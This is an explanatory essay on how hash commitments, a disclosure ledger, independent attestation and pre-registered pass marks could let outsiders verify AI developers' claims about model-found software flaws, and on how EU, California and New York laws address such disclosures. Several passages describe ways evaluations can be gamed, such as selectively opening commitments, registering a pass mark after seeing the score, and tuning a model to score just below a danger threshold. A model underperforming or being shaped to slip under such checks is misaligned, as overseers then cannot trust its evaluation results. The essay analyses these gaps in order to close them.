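Larch publishes 535 in April. In August, after the repair, it publishes the word MAIL, and anyone can redo the sum. If Larch instead claimed in August to have found a flaw in a program called NAIL, the sum would come to 326, not 535, and the claim would fail.

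The toy function is too weak for real use because it has only 1,000 possible codes, so Larch could quickly find another word that also gives 535. Carlini and colleagues used a standard function, SHA-3-224, which has about 2.7 × 10⁶⁷ possible codes. To prepare two documents with the same code, Anthropic would need roughly 5 × 10³³ tries, far more than any existing computer could make.

A rival could also guess Larch's secret. If it suspects that the secret is one of 20 program names, it can compute the code for each name and see which one matches. A stronger function doesn't prevent this, because the rival can run it too. Larch would have to add a long random string to the document before computing the code, and publish the string along with the document. This step is necessary for something as predictable as a single exam answer, but usually not for a full technical report, which is much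 harder to guess.

### The 15 codes in the Mythos post

The April post has 15 codes, eight for working demonstrations and seven for written reports. Six seem to form three pairs, each a report and a demonstration of the same attack, so the codes probably cover about 12 flaws or attacks. These include attacks on web browsers, a way past a phone's lock screen and flaws in encryption libraries. The codes can therefore support the post's examples but not its claim of thousands of serious flaws.

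Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each code with a link to the document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of Anthropic reporting the flaw to the software's maker. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August. The list of codes has no reporting dates, so outsiders can't work out when each document is due.

On 17 July, the post still showed all 15 codes, so readers had no documents to check against them. This delay was within the limit for any flaw reported since 4 March. Once a link appears, a reader can download the file, compute its SHA-3-224 code and compare it with the code originally posted. The reader will need an old copy of the post, because Anthropic promised to replace the code with the link.

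The newer disclosure ledger can't replace the missing documents. Anthropic's dashboard lists a flaw in Firecracker, a program that keeps customers' systems separate on shared machines. Its short description resembles that of an unnamed flaw in the April post, and the two may well be the same. But the ledger uses a different hash function on a different document, so only the original file can show what Anthropic had on 7 April.

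### A ledger of 7,349 entries

Anthropic launched the ledger on 22 May, and it had 7,349 entries by 2 November. Each entry starts as a code and a date. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw to the maintainer, it adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure window closes, it names the software and normally publishes the hashed document.

The document includes the severity ratings that Claude and any outside firm had given by the time Anthropic computed the code. If the firm later changes its rating, Anthropic shows the new rating beside the original. The severity of Claude's findings is disputed, so it helps that Anthropic can't quietly rewrite a rating that turned out to be too high.

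Two entries for the encryption library wolfSSL show how much a reader can check in practice. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), the company reported the first flaw and committed to its document with a hash on 5 April, the maintainers fixed the flaw on 7 May, and Anthropic revealed it on 20 May. Anyone can download the document and check it against the hash. But the ledger didn't exist until two days after the reveal date, so unless Anthropic had already published the hash elsewhere, outsiders received it together with the document. In that case, a match shows only that Anthropic hashed its own file correctly. The maintainers can better confirm the April date because they received the report.

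The hashed document for that flaw also has a blank where the exact software version should be. Anthropic says a blank can mean either that it didn't know a detail or that it chose not to commit to it.

Readers can't check the second entry at all. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* includes a full report and gives 2 June as the date Anthropic revealed the flaw. On 1 December, Anthropic was still withholding the hashed document, saying that it mentions other flaws that aren't public yet. That is a good reason to wait, but for six months readers have been unable to tell whether the published report matches the original. Anthropic could have avoided this by putting the references to other flaws in a separate document with its own hash.

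### Whose dates?

A commitment is most useful when outsiders know that the code was public before some later event. The ledger's dates don't establish this. Anthropic takes them from its own records and warns that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the code.

The dates on which Anthropic reveals flaws have a similar problem. Garrity compared the ledger with Anthropic's headline figures and found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates in about its first three months, and that the listed reveal dates weren't the days entries had appeared. The second wolfSSL flaw may be an example, because its reveal date falls in a period when, by his account, the ledger didn't change.

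Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had repaired before Anthropic reported them. Readers might want the ledger to show whether Claude found these flaws independently or after the repairs were public, when finding them is much easier. A reliable commitment date from before a repair would show that Claude found the flaw independently, but a date from Anthropic's records would convince only people who already trust Anthropic.

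Anthropic could fix this with little extra work, because it already computes a single code for all the data behind each version of its dashboard. If it sent that code to an independent timestamping service whenever the ledger changed, outsiders would have proof that each entry existed by a certain time. Until then, they can save their own copies.

### What a matching code doesn't prove

Carlini and colleagues say in a footnote that the hashed files "could be empty". Opening a file settles whether it is empty, but the code inside doesn't show that the flaw is real, which is for the maintainer to judge. It also doesn't show that Claude found the flaw without help, or how many attempts it took.

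A code can't reveal false data either. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. If Volkswagen had published a code for every test record, each record would still have matched its code.

A developer can also choose which documents to open. Suppose Larch publishes codes for 100 predictions about which programs contain serious flaws, then opens only the ten that proved correct. All ten would pass the check, and readers who forgot the other 90 codes would see a perfect record.

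Anthropic counters this with a rule that it never removes a code from its ledger, so readers can count the unopened and withdrawn entries. When Garrity examined the ledger in late summer, Anthropic had withdrawn 245 of its 2,736 entries (9%), more than it had listed as fixed.

Anthropic withdraws an entry if it retracts the finding or learns that the flaw was already known, but also if someone edits the details, because any edit changes the code. If an entry is withdrawn before Anthropic has revealed the flaw, readers see only the code and the date, so they can't tell a retracted finding from a corrected typo. Anthropic could add a one-word reason to each of these entries without helping attackers.

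The rule also protects only what goes into the ledger. Failed attempts to build an attack and suspected flaws that reviewers rejected may never get a code.

### Letting outsiders choose what to open

Larch could deal with selective opening by letting an outsider choose which tasks it opens. It would publish a separate code for each of the 50 tasks in its hacking test, and the outsider would then pick a few at random for Larch to open. If ten of the 50 are much easier than Larch claimed, a random choice of five tasks will miss all ten about 31% of the time, and a random choice of ten will miss them about 8% of the time.

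Larch would have to replace the revealed tasks before its next test. It could reveal weapons questions to a government institute instead of the public. The institute could still use the codes to confirm that it had received the same questions Larch committed to before the test.

This would also improve on the redacted example question that outside reviewers have asked developers to publish, because a developer that picks its own example will probably pick a good one.

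### Letting someone else read it

If Larch can never publish a document, it can show it to an independent reader who reports on it. The STREAM checklist accepts this practice, called attestation, in place of hazardous details. McCaslin and colleagues also allow it for other details whenever a developer reasonably believes that publishing them would be against the public interest. That flexibility is sensible, but it lets the developer judge what is in the public interest.

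An attestation is more useful if it describes how the withheld material affects the published conclusions. "We have read the withheld appendix" confirms little more than that the appendix exists. A reviewer could instead write, "The appendix describes 14 further tests, and none of them weakens the conclusion in section 3," which is much more useful and reveals almost nothing dangerous. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports come close to this second kind of attestation.

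Attestation works well with a hash commitment. If the independent reader quotes the document's hash, Larch can't later show a regulator a different version and claim that the reader approved it.

Larch could also give approved researchers access to the model, including a version without safeguards. They could then run tests that Larch's own testers hadn't thought of, which they couldn't do by reading alone. This is the riskiest option, because a stolen login could give a criminal the same access.

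### Writing down the pass mark first

Some withheld details aren't dangerous to publish, such as the result that would have changed the developer's mind. Under STREAM, developers should also say whether they pre-registered that result, meaning they recorded it before running the test. Social scientists adopted pre-registration to stop researchers from choosing a method after seeing the data.

For its hacking test, Larch could register the 50 programs, the checkpoint, the scaffold and the number of tries, and add that it will treat the model as dangerous if the model finds 33 or more flaws. Larch could publish this plan immediately, or publish only the plan's code if it worries that staff might tune the model to score just below 33. After the test, it would publish the plan with the results.

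Pre-registration would also expose missing tests. If Larch registers ten tests and reports four, readers will know to ask about the other six.

A developer could cheat by running the test privately and registering a convenient pass mark after seeing the score. An independent timestamp doesn't prevent this, but an outside tester can by withholding the questions until Larch has registered its plan. A developer with a good reason to change its plan, such as a faulty task, can do so openly by keeping the old version and explaining the change.

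Developers could publish failure rates with even less trouble. Anthropic could report how many flaws Mythos Preview tried to exploit and how often it succeeded without telling attackers anything about a particular flaw. These figures would fill the largest gap in Anthropic's dashboard.

### What the law requires

As of late 2026, the law has begun to require some of this. The EU AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027.

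| Law | What the public gets | What only officials get | Misleading statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summaries of the safety framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | The fuller framework and model report, and reports of serious incidents | Fines for misleading information supplied to the Commission on request |
| California, SB 53 | The safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | A ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
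| New York, RAISE Act | The safety framework | Incident reports, due within 72 hours | The attorney general can sue over false statements |

Most of the new detail goes to officials. Under the European code, a model report should include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the EU's AI Office should see the kinds of examples that developers have kept out of their public system cards. Readers benefit only if officials notice a problem and act on it.

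SB 53 has the most useful rule on redactions. Developers may remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years. Under a rule like this, a developer would find it hard to justify writing only "[Appendix redacted]". If developers also published a cryptographic hash of the full text (a short code computed from it), a court could confirm years later that nobody had altered the text.

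The act also requires large developers to say how involved outside evaluators were in assessing a model, but it does not require them to list every tester.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies to both reassuring and alarming claims, but only about catastrophic risk, which roughly means incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A claim about how often a model exploits browser flaws may not be covered. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably include Larch's "below professional level" claim. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the act's strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. General laws against deceptive advertising may cover launch posts too, but a regulator would have to show that a claim was likely to mislead customers about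 something that mattered to them.

None of these three laws requires developers to publish an independent check of their claims. Illinois's SB 315 introduces annual audits starting in 2028. How much the audits help outside readers will depend on what the auditors examine and how much of their findings becomes public. For example, an auditor can confirm that Larch followed its own policy without asking whether 50 programs were enough to support its conclusion.

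The White House accord of September 2026 also covers an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. If the auditor reports only to the board, the public will learn only that an audit took place.

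### Cost, security and empty compliance

Computing a hash takes almost no effort, but the work around it can take a lot of staff time. In June, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send all its suspected flaws to maintainers at its pace until then. Anthropic has since sped up, but preparing documents for publication still takes staff time away from getting flaws repaired. McCaslin and colleagues also note that staff write model reports under intense time pressure. It therefore makes sense to start with measures that take little work, such as failure rates, registered pass marks and reasons for withdrawals.

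The security objection is stronger for some measures than others. Each regulator or tester who receives a full report adds another chance for it to be stolen, so a weapons protocol should go to very few people. A fixed date for opening documents can also do harm, because most of the flaws Anthropic has reported have no known repair. Publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw on day 135 would keep a promise to readers but put the software's users at risk.

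Anthropic's policy allows it to delay revealing flaws, but makes it hard to tell whether a delay is caution or evasion. Garrity found that the policy includes a 90-day limit, a 45-day wait after a repair, a possible 14-day extension and a right to change deadlines in extenuating circumstances. In June, Anthropic had not revealed ten flaws that had passed the 90-day limit, and 168 more were due to pass it within a month. A short status note on each overdue entry, such as "no repair yet" or "maintainer asked for more time", would explain the delay without revealing the flaw.

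Developers can also comply without telling readers anything useful. Larch could publish thousands of codes, a signed statement that an auditor had read its appendix, and a registered pass mark so high that no model would reach it. A regulator with a checklist might accept all three as openness. A reader can test for this by asking what Larch would have had to publish if its model had done badly. If the codes, statement and verdict would have been the same, the disclosures provide no evidence that the model is safe.
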